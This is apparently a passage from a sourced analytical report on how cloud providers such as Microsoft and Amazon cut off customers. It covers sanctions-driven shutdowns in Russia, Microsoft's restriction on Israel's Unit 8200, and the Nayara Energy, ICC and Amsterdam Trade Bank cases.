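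If all these products were cut off, Microsoft went further than the text of the law required. It may have been cautious, since a court could read the ban on "typical components" of business software suites broadly. It may also have been unable to separate products that it sold in bundles. Either explanation would make this a compelled cut-off, but Microsoft's lawyers would still have decided how cautious to be.

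The date also changed. Softline, citing unofficial information, said Microsoft was considering a delay until the end of March, and Microsoft did not answer reporters' questions. The shutdowns began on the evening of 16 May, eight weeks after the deadline. According to a Softline post reported in Interfax's *Microsoft starts rolling disconnection of its cloud products in Russia* (2024), Microsoft disconnected customers in batches of five to ten, starting with Power BI, Visio (a drawing program) and Project (a planning tool). Power BI and Project belong to categories that the EU had named. Softline said that Azure, Teams and the rest would follow, so the evidence that Microsoft exceeded the ban is weaker than the long lists suggest.

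The Moscow Times' *Microsoft Blocks Russian Corporate Clients From Cloud Services, Vendor Says* (2024) covered the same post on 17 May 2024, the same day as Interfax's report. Later copies of the article are dated July 2024 and April 2026, so they can look like reports of further waves of shutdowns.

Much less is known about Amazon and Google. Softline shared a similar letter from Amazon, but when The Record asked, AWS said only that it had accepted no new Russian customers since March 2022 and that its policies had not changed. Nobody has published a count of how many companies Amazon, Microsoft or Google disconnected in 2024.

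### The shortage of March 2022

Soon after the invasion, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported a coming shortage of computing power for state systems, which the digital ministry denied would be critical, as Blocks and Files' *Could Russia plug the cloud gap with abandoned Western tech?* explains. Early translations of the report were misleading, and headlines said that Russia would run out of data storage within two months. OODA Loop's *Russia Faces IT Crisis With Only Two Months of Data Storage Capacity* summarises the report, which covered a meeting at the ministry on 9 March. The ministry discussed buying up commercial capacity and taking over equipment that departing companies left behind.

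The shortage seems to have been real, but the big three can have caused only part of it. Their freeze sent new customers to Russian providers just as those providers were struggling to buy equipment, but it removed no machines from the country, because none of the three had data centres there. Chipmakers and server companies had paused sales, and banks weren't lending. DatacenterDynamics reported that hardware prices had "skyrocketed", but gave no figure. Public bodies' demand for computing had also risen by 20%, partly because of city surveillance systems.

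In ICT.Moscow's *Russian Companies Massively Switch to Russian Cloud Services* (2022), the telecoms company MTS said that requests to move to its cloud had risen tenfold in the week of 28 February to 4 March, and its rival MegaFon reported a fivefold rise in demand. Rostelecom, one of the largest providers, saw no increase. These are the companies' own figures, and they count enquiries, many of which may not have led to a move. Microsoft announced its freeze on the last day of that week, and Amazon and Google followed later, so customers were reacting to the war and to what they expected Western companies to do.

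### How far Russian providers filled the gap

After Western providers left, Russia's cloud infrastructure market passed its pre-war forecast for 2025 a year early. The research firm iKS-Consulting put spending at 39.4 billion roubles in 2020 and forecast 54 billion for 2021 and 140 billion for 2025 (ICT.Moscow, 2021). Its estimate for 2024 was 165.6 billion, up 36.3% on the year before, according to www1.ru's *В России зафиксирован рост облачных сервисов* ("Growth in cloud services recorded in Russia", 2024). The five providers that www1.ru lists as major players are all Russian.

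The same figures imply growth of about 50% a year in 2022 and 2023, compared with 37% in 2021 and 36% in 2024. This is roughly consistent with Russian companies having switched to domestic providers during the freeze, before the general cut-off. But the evidence is weak, because the 2021 figure is a forecast, inflation accounts for some of the rise, and iKS-Consulting credited the growth in 2024 mainly to demand for AI. Foreign clouds also had only about 7% of the market before the war, according to a second-hand account on BestHub. If that is right, even a complete move by their customers would explain only a small part of the market's tripling.

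Replacing software was harder than replacing machines. Up to 90% of Russian corporate and state customers used Microsoft products, The Record reported, and large banks asked the government to let them delay the switch to Russian technology until 2027. www1.ru's *Russia Lacks Domestic Programs to Replace Sanctioned Software for Large-Scale Production* (2023) described gaps in Russian software for industry. Ukraine's foreign intelligence service later counted 837 software needs that Russian products did not adequately meet, according to Odessa Journal's *Foreign Intelligence Service*. Ukraine has an interest in making sanctions look effective, but Russian sources broadly agree with it on this point.

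Many companies kept running their old programs, which can work for years without their makers' help when installed on a company's own servers. Using official statistics, HSE University in Moscow found that new purchases of foreign systems had almost stopped while demand for maintaining existing ones had grown. Employment in Russia's IT sector rose from 682,000 at the end of 2021 to 915,000 in March 2024.

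Some companies evaded the restrictions by buying Microsoft subscriptions through foreign accounts, and government agencies and large corporations reportedly obtained banned technology through intermediaries abroad. No reliable figure exists for how much they bought, because both buyers and sellers hide these purchases.

The time customers needed to leave their providers in 2024 therefore varied widely. The mobile operator Tele2 had already replaced its Microsoft products and said its clients would notice nothing. A bank built around SAP or Oracle software might need years. Nobody seems to have measured the typical time, but almost every customer had more warning than Parler. They had two years to see the risk, then about ten weeks between Microsoft's letter and the first disconnections.

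### Was this private power?

The decision was partly the providers' own. In March 2022, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all refused customers they could lawfully have served, within a week of one another. The effect was limited because Russian cloud companies already held most of the market.

The claim doesn't fit 2024 well. For two years, investors and the Ukrainian government had urged these companies to end their Russian contracts. The companies could have looked for ways to do so, but they chose to keep most of their customers. Then an EU law made them stop. It also removed their main reason for hesitating, the fear of breaching contracts, since a supplier can hardly be in breach for refusing to do something illegal. Microsoft still had some choice over which products to include and how quickly to act, but the EU decided that Russian companies would lose their business software.

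The EU's decision also affected an American company, Microsoft, before the United States had imposed its own ban. According to BIS, the US export-control agency, the American ban on cloud-based services for the same kinds of software took effect on 12 September 2024, almost four months after Microsoft's shutdowns began.

### Did the loss of cloud service change Russian policy?

No provider offered to restore service if a customer changed its behaviour. Under the EU ban, a company's own conduct hardly mattered. A Russian furniture maker that opposed the war lost its design software just as an arms supplier did, because both were established in Russia. Microsoft therefore could not use the threat of a cutoff to influence either company.

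Western cloud providers had little direct leverage over the Russian state, the more interesting target. AWS refused its business, and an analyst at Synergy Research Group told Haider and Modrich that the government didn't run its operations on Western platforms. Kommersant's source, however, said that some departments had used foreign clouds. Russia continued fighting after both the freeze and the cut-off.

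Russia's technology policy did move towards greater independence. On 30 March 2022, President Putin signed Decree No. 166, which restricts foreign software in state bodies and critical infrastructure (B1, *Software localization drivers*, 2024). The withdrawals may have hastened this shift, but they didn't start it. *Russia's Quest for Digital Sovereignty* (Epifanova and Dietrich, 2022) already described a drive for technological independence in the month of the invasion.

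The state made a clearer concession on surveillance. In March 2022 the digital ministry proposed to drop a rule that telecoms companies expand their storage of users' data by 15%, and to stop requiring them to store video traffic. The proposal was a way to save disk space, evidently made in part because equipment was scarce. No Western provider had asked for it.

Russia also put pressure on providers. Bailiffs pursued Google's Russian subsidiary over a fine of 7.2 billion roubles for failing to remove banned content, and the authorities seized its bank account. In May 2022 the subsidiary said it expected to go bankrupt, Fortune (2022) reported. AWS had no offices or servers in the country, so Russia could seize much less from it.

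None of these policy changes can be attributed to the cloud providers' withdrawal alone. In the same weeks, Russia lost access to advanced chips, new servers and much of the Western financial system, and any of these losses could have pushed it towards self-sufficiency. The cut-off of May 2024 has a clearer starting date, so a researcher could estimate its effect by comparing Russian manufacturers that depended on the banned cloud software with similar ones that had already replaced it. This would measure how much production Russia lost, but not whether the loss changed what the government did.

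## What did Microsoft's 2025 restriction on an Israeli military unit achieve?

On 25 September 2025, Microsoft announced that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli Ministry of Defense. It didn't name the unit, but the press identified it as Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence arm. Microsoft was enforcing its own terms of service, as Amazon had done with Parler, and no sanction or court order required it to act. Unlike Parler, this customer was part of a friendly government at war.

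Seven weeks before the restriction, journalists reported that the unit kept a huge store of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. By the time Microsoft acted, the unit had apparently moved the calls elsewhere.

### A million calls an hour

In late 2021, Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters. Sariel wanted to store far more intercepted calls than the military's own servers could hold. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reports that Microsoft engineers then worked with the unit to build a separate area for it within Azure. Before that, the unit could keep the calls of tens of thousands of people it considered suspects. With Azure, it began to keep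 the calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. Israeli sources described the goal as "a million calls an hour".

The three outlets published their findings on 6 August 2025. They had interviewed 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and the Guardian had obtained internal Microsoft documents. Three of the intelligence sources said the unit had used the calls to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza. Several sources insisted the project had saved Israeli lives by exposing attacks in advance.

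Microsoft replied that Nadella had attended the 2021 meeting for only ten minutes, and that the company had never known of any surveillance of civilians on its services. After publication, an Israeli military spokesperson went further and denied that Microsoft had ever helped the military store or process data. That denial is hard to believe, because Microsoft had already said publicly that it sold Azure services to the ministry, and military officials later told reporters that the unit had backed up its data before losing access.

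### What Microsoft could see

Microsoft had already investigated itself once, amid employee protests over reports that the Israeli military used Azure and Microsoft's AI services in the Gaza war. Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that its technology had harmed people in Gaza, or that Israel's defense ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. Microsoft added that it couldn't see what customers did with its software on their own machines, or what the ministry did on other companies' clouds.

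Neither of those limits explains why the first review missed the phone calls, since the calls were on Microsoft's own machines. On 15 August, nine days after the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review because the newspaper had made "additional and precise allegations".

For the second review, the reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and emails. Like the first review, it didn't involve opening the customer's files. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained the method in a message to employees, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. The reviewers found evidence that supported "elements of" the Guardian's reporting, including information about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services.

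Microsoft presumably had most of those records in May, but it seems to have lacked a reason to look at them in the right way. A bill can show that a customer stores thousands of terabytes in the Netherlands, but not whether the data is phone calls or satellite pictures. The Guardian's sources supplied that information. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that some of its sources had information Microsoft could not get without breaking its privacy commitments to customers.

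Some Microsoft employees may have known more than the company's leaders did. +972 Magazine reported that engineers dealt with the unit daily and that some had served in it. One intelligence source said managers at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary knew the files were audio, and that "you don't have to be a genius" to work out the rest. If this is true, people at Microsoft already had the relevant knowledge, but it hadn't reached those who decide on cut-offs.

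Microsoft enforced a condition on conduct it couldn't observe, but only because outsiders observed that conduct. A provider that relies on outsiders will mostly catch customers whose own staff talk to journalists. It also has trouble proving its case. Microsoft has never confirmed that the unit's files were intercepted calls, or said whether they helped the military choose targets.

### What Microsoft disabled, and what it left running

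Smith wrote that Microsoft had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including particular cloud storage and AI services, but he didn't list them. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) reported that the unit lost access to Microsoft's large-scale data processing, including AI analysis tools. The newspaper said Azure's advantages were fast processing and pattern recognition as well as storage.

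Microsoft kept providing almost all its other services to Israel. Smith said that the company's cybersecurity work for the country was unaffected. Fabian reported in *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*, for The Times of Israel, that the military kept its other Microsoft services. Dozens of army units had bought cloud services from the company. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, still described the company as supplying Israel's defense ministry with software, professional services, Azure and Azure AI services, including translation. Microsoft had given the same list in May 2025.

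Microsoft's cut-off was much narrower than Amazon's, which took away every machine Parler had. Microsoft withdrew certain tools from one unit of a ministry that remained its customer.

### The data had already left

Unit 8200 reportedly began moving its files the day after the Guardian's report. Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* reported that the data left Microsoft's servers within days. Microsoft's notice came 50 days after the Guardian's report and 41 days after the company announced its review. The unit therefore had more warning than the 30 days in AWS's standard contract, although it had received no formal notice before then.

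Press reports give two figures for the amount of data, and they measure different things. Leaked documents suggested that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of data from across the Israeli military in July 2025, but +972 Magazine said it couldn't tell how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. CTech's *Microsoft cuts off Israel's Unit 8200 from cloud services after surveillance revelations* describes the other figure, 8,000 terabytes, as the unit's store of intercepted calls. Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* gives it as the most that a Dutch data centre held before the data was hastily moved.

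Could anyone move 8,000 terabytes that quickly? A rough calculation shows that it is feasible. A terabyte is a trillion bytes, and a byte is 8 bits, so the store comes to 6.4 × 10^16 bits. Suppose the unit had a link that carried 100 gigabits (10^11 bits) per second and kept it full. The transfer would take

6.4 × 10^16 ÷ 10^11 = 640,000 seconds, or about 7.4 days.

This is only an illustration, because neither the speed of the unit's connection nor the exact amount it moved is public. Real transfers rarely keep a link full, though a large customer can use several links at once. At the same speed, moving the military's full 11,500 terabytes would take just under 11 days.

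Microsoft may have influenced the speed of the transfer. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights group, complained about Microsoft to Ireland's data protection regulator and submitted screenshots from whistleblowers inside the company. According to The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland* (2025), the ICCL alleges that Microsoft sharply raised the limits on how much data the ministry could send to and from its storage accounts at one time, and that the bulk transfer would have been impossible otherwise. The ICCL also says that Microsoft opened its review only after it had finished helping with the transfer.

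Microsoft answered that customers own their data, that this customer chose to move it, and that the move "in no way impeded" the investigation. The last claim is plausible, because the reviewers never intended to open the files. But the move put the files out of reach of European regulators, who might have wanted to examine them.

If the allegation is right, Microsoft had some control over how quickly its customer could leave. If the old limits had held the transfer to 10 gigabits per second, it would have taken 74 days, until about 20 October, and a third of the calls would still have been on Microsoft's machines when the company disabled the services. The unit would then have had to negotiate for them or lose them. It isn't clear, though, that anyone senior at Microsoft knew about the higher limits, which staff may have granted as a routine response to a customer's request. And a provider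 that deliberately slowed a customer's departure would frighten its other customers even more than one that cut somebody off.

### How long the unit went without service

The unit may have gone almost no time without storage, because it copied its data while Microsoft's service still worked. Military officials told Fabian that no information was lost. The unit reportedly planned to use Amazon, though neither Amazon nor the military would comment to the Guardian. Microsoft later told The Irish Times only that the customer had moved the data to another provider.

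Unit 8200 was in a far better position than Parler, which had struggled to find any host. The Israeli army already stored some internal data with AWS, so the unit probably needed to expand an existing arrangement more than find a new supplier. Cost was not a major obstacle either, since one source told +972 Magazine that Azure had cost significantly more than buying servers would have.

Copying recordings doesn't recreate the software that transcribes, translates and searches them. Israel Hayom predicted that the switch would take time and technical work, and might make intelligence analysis less efficient in the short term. Nobody has published the date when the full system was working again, so replacing the tools could have taken anywhere from a few days to months.

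Israeli officials said the cut-off did no harm. The Defense Ministry said it had "acted through all required methods to ensure there would be no harm", according to All Israel News' *IDF says it preempted Microsoft ban on Intelligence unit's cloud access*. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, quotes other officials from the Israeli press as saying there was "no damage to the operational capabilities of the IDF". A military has reason to say this whether or not it is true. On the same day, Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* argued that the block was liable to harm national security, because recorded calls let the military catch people discussing attacks. That argument assumes the military would lose the ability to store the calls, which it apparently didn't.

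### Reporters, employees, investors and European law

Microsoft made the decision itself. Smith wrote that "like every company, we decide what products and services to offer". But several groups had been pressing the company, and some had more influence than others.

Press reporting seems to have mattered more than pressure from employees or investors. Employees had been protesting since at least May 2024. A year later, an engineer interrupted Nadella's speech at a company conference and asked him to show "how Microsoft is killing Palestinians". That month, Microsoft announced that it had found nothing wrong. In July, 60 investors asked it to examine how it monitors customers who misuse AI, but Microsoft still didn't restrict anything. Then the Guardian and its partners published detailed allegations about a particular unit, and Microsoft opened a new review within nine days.

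Employees also mattered. Some of the reporters' sources worked at Microsoft, and somebody had leaked its internal documents, so the press coverage was partly the staff's doing. Protests also made it harder for Microsoft to ignore the article. In August, activists got into Smith's office, and he addressed his notice of 25 September to employees, telling them he knew many of them cared about the subject. Microsoft did not become more tolerant of the protests as a result. The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025) reports that a dozen protesting employees had been fired or arrested.

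The investors probably had less influence. They could embarrass Microsoft's management, but they held too few shares to outvote it. Their combined stake was worth $80 million, in a company with annual revenue of $281.7 billion.

European law is harder to weigh. Since the calls were stored in the Netherlands and Ireland, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may apply to them. It allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, which for Microsoft would be about $11.3 billion. Microsoft had estimated in 2023 that its partnership with Unit 8200 would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years. Even $900 million would be less than 0.1% of its revenue over that period. On financial grounds alone, a company could easily decide that the customer wasn't worth the risk, even if it thought a maximum fine very unlikely.

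In 2022 Israel's Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders "to prevent or restrict services" to Israel. But no European authority had issued such an order by September 2025, and the ICCL didn't complain to the Irish regulator until ten weeks after the cut-off. Smith cited privacy and the terms of service, and did not mention legal liability. Microsoft therefore seems to have acted by choice, though with some fear of European law.

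The case also partly contradicts the prediction that providers will be most reluctant to cut off customers such as a friendly government's ministry. Microsoft did restrict such a customer, Unit 8200, but it acted slowly, kept the measure narrow, and waited for evidence that other customers would find hard to dismiss. Customers such as banks and hospitals therefore had little reason to fear that Microsoft would cut them off too.

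### Did the surveillance stop?

There is no public evidence that Unit 8200 stopped collecting the calls, deleted the ones it had or changed how it used them. Microsoft noted in its final summary that the ministry apparently planned to move the data to a competitor's cloud. There is therefore no sign that the cut-off gave Microsoft leverage over the unit.

Microsoft could fairly object that it never promised to end the surveillance. Smith described its aim as making sure "our services are not used for mass surveillance of civilians". By that standard Microsoft probably succeeded with this data store, though mainly because the unit had already left. Microsoft can't be sure about other stores, because it doesn't read its customers' files.

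Microsoft told the ministry of its decision and gave it a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms. This left open a way to get the services back, which was more than Amazon offered Parler. But the ministry could get them back this way only by showing that it had kept to the terms all along. Microsoft doesn't appear to have offered to restore the services if the unit gave up its mass collection, and by then the company would have had little to bargain with.

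Human rights groups thought Microsoft had done too little. On 10 October, a group that included Amnesty International, Access Now and Human Rights Watch published a letter asking the company to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies (Human Rights Watch, *Palestine*, 2025). Amnesty International stressed that Microsoft still supplied the ministry with other products for security and military purposes. The ICCL's complaint alleges that Microsoft's processing still enables mass surveillance across the occupied territory.

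The measure was narrow, as critics say, but a wider one might not have ended the surveillance. If Microsoft had withdrawn all its cloud storage from every Israeli unit, Amazon and Google could still have taken the data. Withdrawing Office and Windows would have been a more serious threat. Russian companies found it much harder to replace Western software than Western machines, and the Israeli Defense Ministry kept its Office and Windows licences even when the Finance Ministry pressed it to switch to Google's equivalents. Microsoft withdrew a service that a rival could readily supply and kept supplying the software the ministry was slowest to give up, which limited both the damage to the ministry and any pressure on it to change.

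### The second investigation

In spring 2026, a team from Microsoft's global management arrived in Israel to examine the local sales office's work with the Defense Ministry. In early May, the head of that office, Alon Haimovich, announced that he was leaving after four years, and several managers in its governance department left too. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the investigators were looking at other military units as well as Unit 8200, and at whether the Israeli managers had been open with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

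Microsoft didn't publicly connect the departures with the investigation. Globes reported that Microsoft France would temporarily run the Israeli office, but company sources denied it, according to Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?*. The same article presents the investigation as a business matter as much as an ideological one, because secret breaches of the terms could expose Microsoft to lawsuits and fines in Europe.

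Microsoft published its final summary on 4 June 2026, the date given in Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*. Covington's factual findings hadn't changed since September. Microsoft promised five improvements:

- stricter review of national security deals before it signs them
- closer oversight of employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments
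- regular reviews of its policies on acceptable use, particularly when a project grows or a conflict breaks out
- clearer guidance for employees on what customers may do
- a channel through which employees can report concerns anonymously, which was already running.

Most of these measures are meant to help Microsoft learn about misuse without reading customers' files. The rule on clearances may be the most important, because an employee with an Israeli clearance may know what a military customer is doing but be forbidden to tell headquarters. Microsoft says it will keep obeying clearance laws everywhere, so clearer guidance can only partly solve this problem. With the reporting channel, Microsoft's lawyers might receive the next warning before a newspaper does. That depends on employees trusting the channel, and Microsoft had recently fired several who protested.

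The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* (2026) pointed out that nobody had examined the contents of the military's data and that Microsoft's summary doesn't mention the departures in Israel. The digital rights group EFF had joined a letter on 7 May asking Microsoft to publish its findings and suspend business tied to serious abuses. The employees' campaign continued after the summary. In July 2026 the Israeli news site Ynet reported that a technician at Microsoft in Italy had resigned over the company's support for Unit 8200 and urged his colleagues to act.

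### A smaller contract

The longer-term effect has been on Microsoft's business in Israel. Globes reported in May 2026 that defence computing units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google in the preceding months, leaving Microsoft mainly with simple applications such as desktop software. The newspaper called this an estimate and gave no figures.

The cut-off probably sped up the government's move away from Microsoft, but didn't start it. Amazon and Google had won the government's main cloud contract, Nimbus, in 2021, and ministries were already moving to them. By August 2026 the Finance Ministry had decided to replace Office with Google's Workspace, according to Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026). Microsoft's local image was "at a low" when Amsterdam took over.

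Microsoft's contract with Israel's Defense Ministry is due for renewal at the end of 2026. In May, both sides reportedly wanted to continue on a smaller scale, and neither appears to have announced an outcome since. If they sign a smaller contract, Microsoft will be less exposed to how the military uses Microsoft's cloud systems, but it will also have fewer services to withdraw if it objects again.

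## When sanctions cause a cut-off, is the power the company's or the government's?

Two months before Microsoft restricted Unit 8200, it suspended email and other services at Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner. The European Union had put Nayara on a sanctions list, and Microsoft apparently feared breaking EU law. Unlike the Unit 8200 restriction, the suspension had nothing to do with how the customer used the software. Nobody has produced an EU order requiring Microsoft to suspend the services.

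Sanctions compel cut-offs like this one, but they often don't specify which services a provider must stop, so the provider still has decisions to make. Two customers, or the people winding them up, have taken Microsoft to court over those decisions.

### How a listing becomes a cut-off

The process begins when a government adds a person or company to a sanctions list. In the EU, a listing freezes the target's assets and forbids everyone under EU jurisdiction to make funds or "economic resources" available to it. The ban binds the target's suppliers even if the government doesn't know who they are. American sanctions can work similarly. In February 2025, President Trump issued an order against the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC). It threatened fines and prison for anyone who gave the prosecutor "financial, material, or technological support", according to Quell's (2025)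 report for the Associated Press (AP), *Trump's sanctions on ICC's chief prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*.

The supplier's lawyers then have to decide whether the ban covers what the company sells. An email account isn't obviously an economic resource, but Christakis quotes European Commission guidance that "labour and services can be considered as economic resources". Since the wording is "can be", the lawyers still have to work out which services count.

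Providers have good reason to be cautious. Suppose a customer pays a provider $1 million a year. If the provider keeps serving it for a month while lawyers study the sanctions, it earns about $83,000. If there is a 2% chance that a regulator would treat that month as a breach and impose a $20 million fine, the expected fine is $400,000. If the provider suspends the customer instead, the customer may sue. But contracts usually cap damages at about a year's fees, so a 10% chance of losing in court costs the provider only $100,000 on average. The provider does better to suspend, even though it is 98% likely to get away with continuing. The suspension might cost the customer millions, but the provider has to weigh only the capped damages.

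These numbers are invented, and a real provider would also worry about its reputation. But they show why a company might cut off more than the law requires even if it doesn't want to harm the customer.

After suspending a service, the provider can look for a lawful way to resume it, but the customer has to manage without it in the meantime. The provider may get a licence, which is a government's permission to do something its sanctions would otherwise forbid. It may instead find an exception, or rearrange its work so that nobody bound by the sanctions takes part.

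### Nayara Energy's lost email

Nayara's refinery can process 400,000 barrels of oil a day. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns 49.13% of the business. The EU sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 in its eighteenth package against Russia, citing that stake and the company's part in generating Russian oil revenue.

Microsoft suspended Nayara's Outlook, Teams and other services within days. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* dates the suspension to Monday 28 July, but the Delhi High Court issued notice on Nayara's petition that same day, so the suspension may have started a little earlier. Nayara complained that Microsoft was blocking access to its own data even though it had fully paid for its licences. It turned to Rediff, an Indian provider, for interim email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed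 Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. The interim email couldn't restore staff's old messages and files.

In court, Nayara argued that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. Its supplier was Microsoft's Indian subsidiary, and the Indian government doesn't recognise sanctions that other countries impose unilaterally. Christakis suggests that Microsoft may have stopped the service anyway because EU sanctions bind its European subsidiaries and staff, and a global company's support teams and software are hard to separate by country. If an engineer in Dublin helps run the system that serves a refinery in India, the simplest way to avoid a violation is to suspend the customer everywhere and work out the details later.

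Microsoft restored everything by 30 July, just before a scheduled hearing. Nayara credited the court and told WorldECR that the judges had disposed of the petition in its favour (*Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute*, 2025). But *Delhi High Court disposes of suit after Microsoft restores services* (Verma, 2025) explains that the parties ended the case because the service was back. The case therefore left open whether EU sanctions can justify a suspension in India. Microsoft said only that it was talking to the EU about continuing the service. Neither side has published a licence or a letter of reassurance.

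Nayara was still under EU sanctions when Microsoft restored its email. Either Microsoft had changed its view of what the sanctions required, in which case the original suspension was largely its own choice, or it had waited until EU officials privately told it that it could continue, in which case the EU had more control than the public record shows. Either way, the lawsuit probably made Microsoft look for an answer faster.

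The email outage was also a small part of the listing's effect on Nayara. The company had to scale back operations at its refinery because it was short of fuel storage and shipowners wanted to end their contracts, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Restoring Microsoft's services did not bring the ships back.

### Who disconnected the prosecutor?

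The ICC, in The Hague, tries individuals for war crimes and other atrocities. In November 2024 its judges issued arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and his former defence minister. Trump responded in February 2025 by sanctioning Karim Khan, the court's chief prosecutor.

On 15 May the AP, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft didn't respond to the AP's questions. British banks had also blocked Khan's accounts. In a statement of 28 May, Microsoft (2025) said it had been in touch with the court since February "throughout the process that resulted in the disconnection of its sanctioned official". It added that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the ICC.

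The AP wrote about Khan's account, while Microsoft was defending its service to the institution, though many people read Microsoft's statement as a denial of the AP's story. Both agree that Khan lost his access but leave open who took it away. Microsoft avoids the question by referring to a "process that resulted in" a disconnection. Satariano (2025) wrote in *Europe’s Growing Fear*, a New York Times article, that Microsoft had "helped suspend" the account.

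Microsoft gave a firmer answer in February 2026, when Hugh Milward, its British head of corporate affairs, told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that disconnecting Khan was the court's decision, "not Microsoft's" (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Martin Wrigley, an MP, pointed out that Khan would hardly have stopped using his own account. Milward replied that the ICC can switch its own users on and off, just as Parliament's IT department can. Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record (Briefly, *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*). The company apparently still maintains that the court controls its users' access, so the correction doesn't settle the matter.

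It's plausible that Microsoft told the court it couldn't continue serving a sanctioned man, and that the court removed him to keep the service for its other 900 or so staff. This is speculation, but if it's right, the threat of a wider cut-off changed what the court did, and Microsoft could truthfully say it had never suspended the court.

Mezha's *European governments worried about dependence on American technology* reports that Microsoft also said in 2025 that it had changed its policies to better protect customers in similar situations. American law had therefore probably left it some choice.

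In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the ICC would replace Microsoft Office with openDesk, a set of open-source office programs that a German government company maintains. The United States meanwhile kept sanctioning ICC officials, and by August 2026 it had sanctioned nine of the 18 judges, including the court's president, and both deputy prosecutors (Corder 2026, *ICC slams US decision to sanction the court's president*).

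Microsoft then stopped working with the ICC because of the American sanctions, according to a 24 September report in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) ("Microsoft ended cooperation with the ICC because of US restrictions"). On 9 October, Washington announced sanctions on the court itself and a ban on transactions with it, according to AFP's *US announces sanctions on ICC, hours after Nobel award to former judge* (2026). If both dates are right, Microsoft left before any American sanction applied to the court as a whole. It may have expected that sanction. It may also have found no safe way to serve the court without serving the half of its judges who were already under sanctions. Almost 11 months after the news of the court's switch to openDesk, Anderson (2026), in *US sanctions*, was still asking on 30 September how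 the court would end its reliance on American technology.

### One bank, two providers

Amsterdam Trade Bank (ATB) was a small Dutch bank with 23,000 private account holders. Russia's Alfa-Bank owned 78% of it. After Russia invaded Ukraine, ATB publicly blamed Russia for the war, but the United States still put it under sanctions on 6 April 2022. Microsoft shut down ATB's systems eight days later, and eight days after that a Dutch court declared the bank bankrupt, although it was solvent.

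The bank's court-appointed trustees said that Microsoft had acted much sooner than it needed to, according to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine. They had a fairly strong case, because the US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, had allowed companies until 6 May to wind down their dealings with Alfa-Bank and anything it owned at least half of, and Microsoft acted three weeks before that deadline. But the authorisation, *General License No. 23*, covered only what was "ordinarily incident and necessary" to winding down, so Microsoft could have doubted that it covered the daily email of a bank still trying to stay in business.

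Amazon was in almost the same legal position as Microsoft but behaved differently. It gave notice that it would withdraw ATB's cloud storage, but quickly cooperated when the trustees took legal action, one of them told GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*. The trustees had set up a foundation to hold the bank's data outside the sanctioned group of companies. Amazon accepted this arrangement and agreed to release 44 terabytes. Microsoft called the arrangement a blatant attempt to get round the sanctions and told the trustees to ask the authorities for an exemption first, which the trustees' lawyer thought would take at least six months.

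The trustees sued, and on 3 May an Amsterdam judge ordered Microsoft to give them access within 48 hours or pay €10 million a day, up to €100 million. He didn't believe Microsoft ran any significant risk by helping a bankruptcy trustee. He also accused the company of playing "hide-and-seek" by not telling the trustees which Microsoft subsidiary they should sue. In *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie* ("The trustee's right to unhindered access to digital records"), the Dutch law firm VBK suggests that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for a court order so that it could show the sanctions authorities it had been forced to help.

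The judge may have been too hard on Microsoft. *Russia sanctions impacting insolvencies* (Wessels, 2023) notes that the Dutch deposit guarantee scheme might have compensated all the account holders anyway, which weakens the argument for risking a sanctions breach on their behalf.

Losing Microsoft probably didn't cause the bank's failure by itself. Deutsche Bank, ING and UBS blocked ATB's accounts, and a technology supplier withdrew its connection to Sepa, the European system for euro payments. A bank that can't make payments will fail even if its email works. But the case does show the problem with suspending service first and seeking permission later. The United States issued a licence specifically for winding down ATB, OFAC's *General License No. 32* (2022), on 5 May, about two weeks after the bank went bankrupt, and Britain followed a week later.

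### Adobe's misreading of Venezuela

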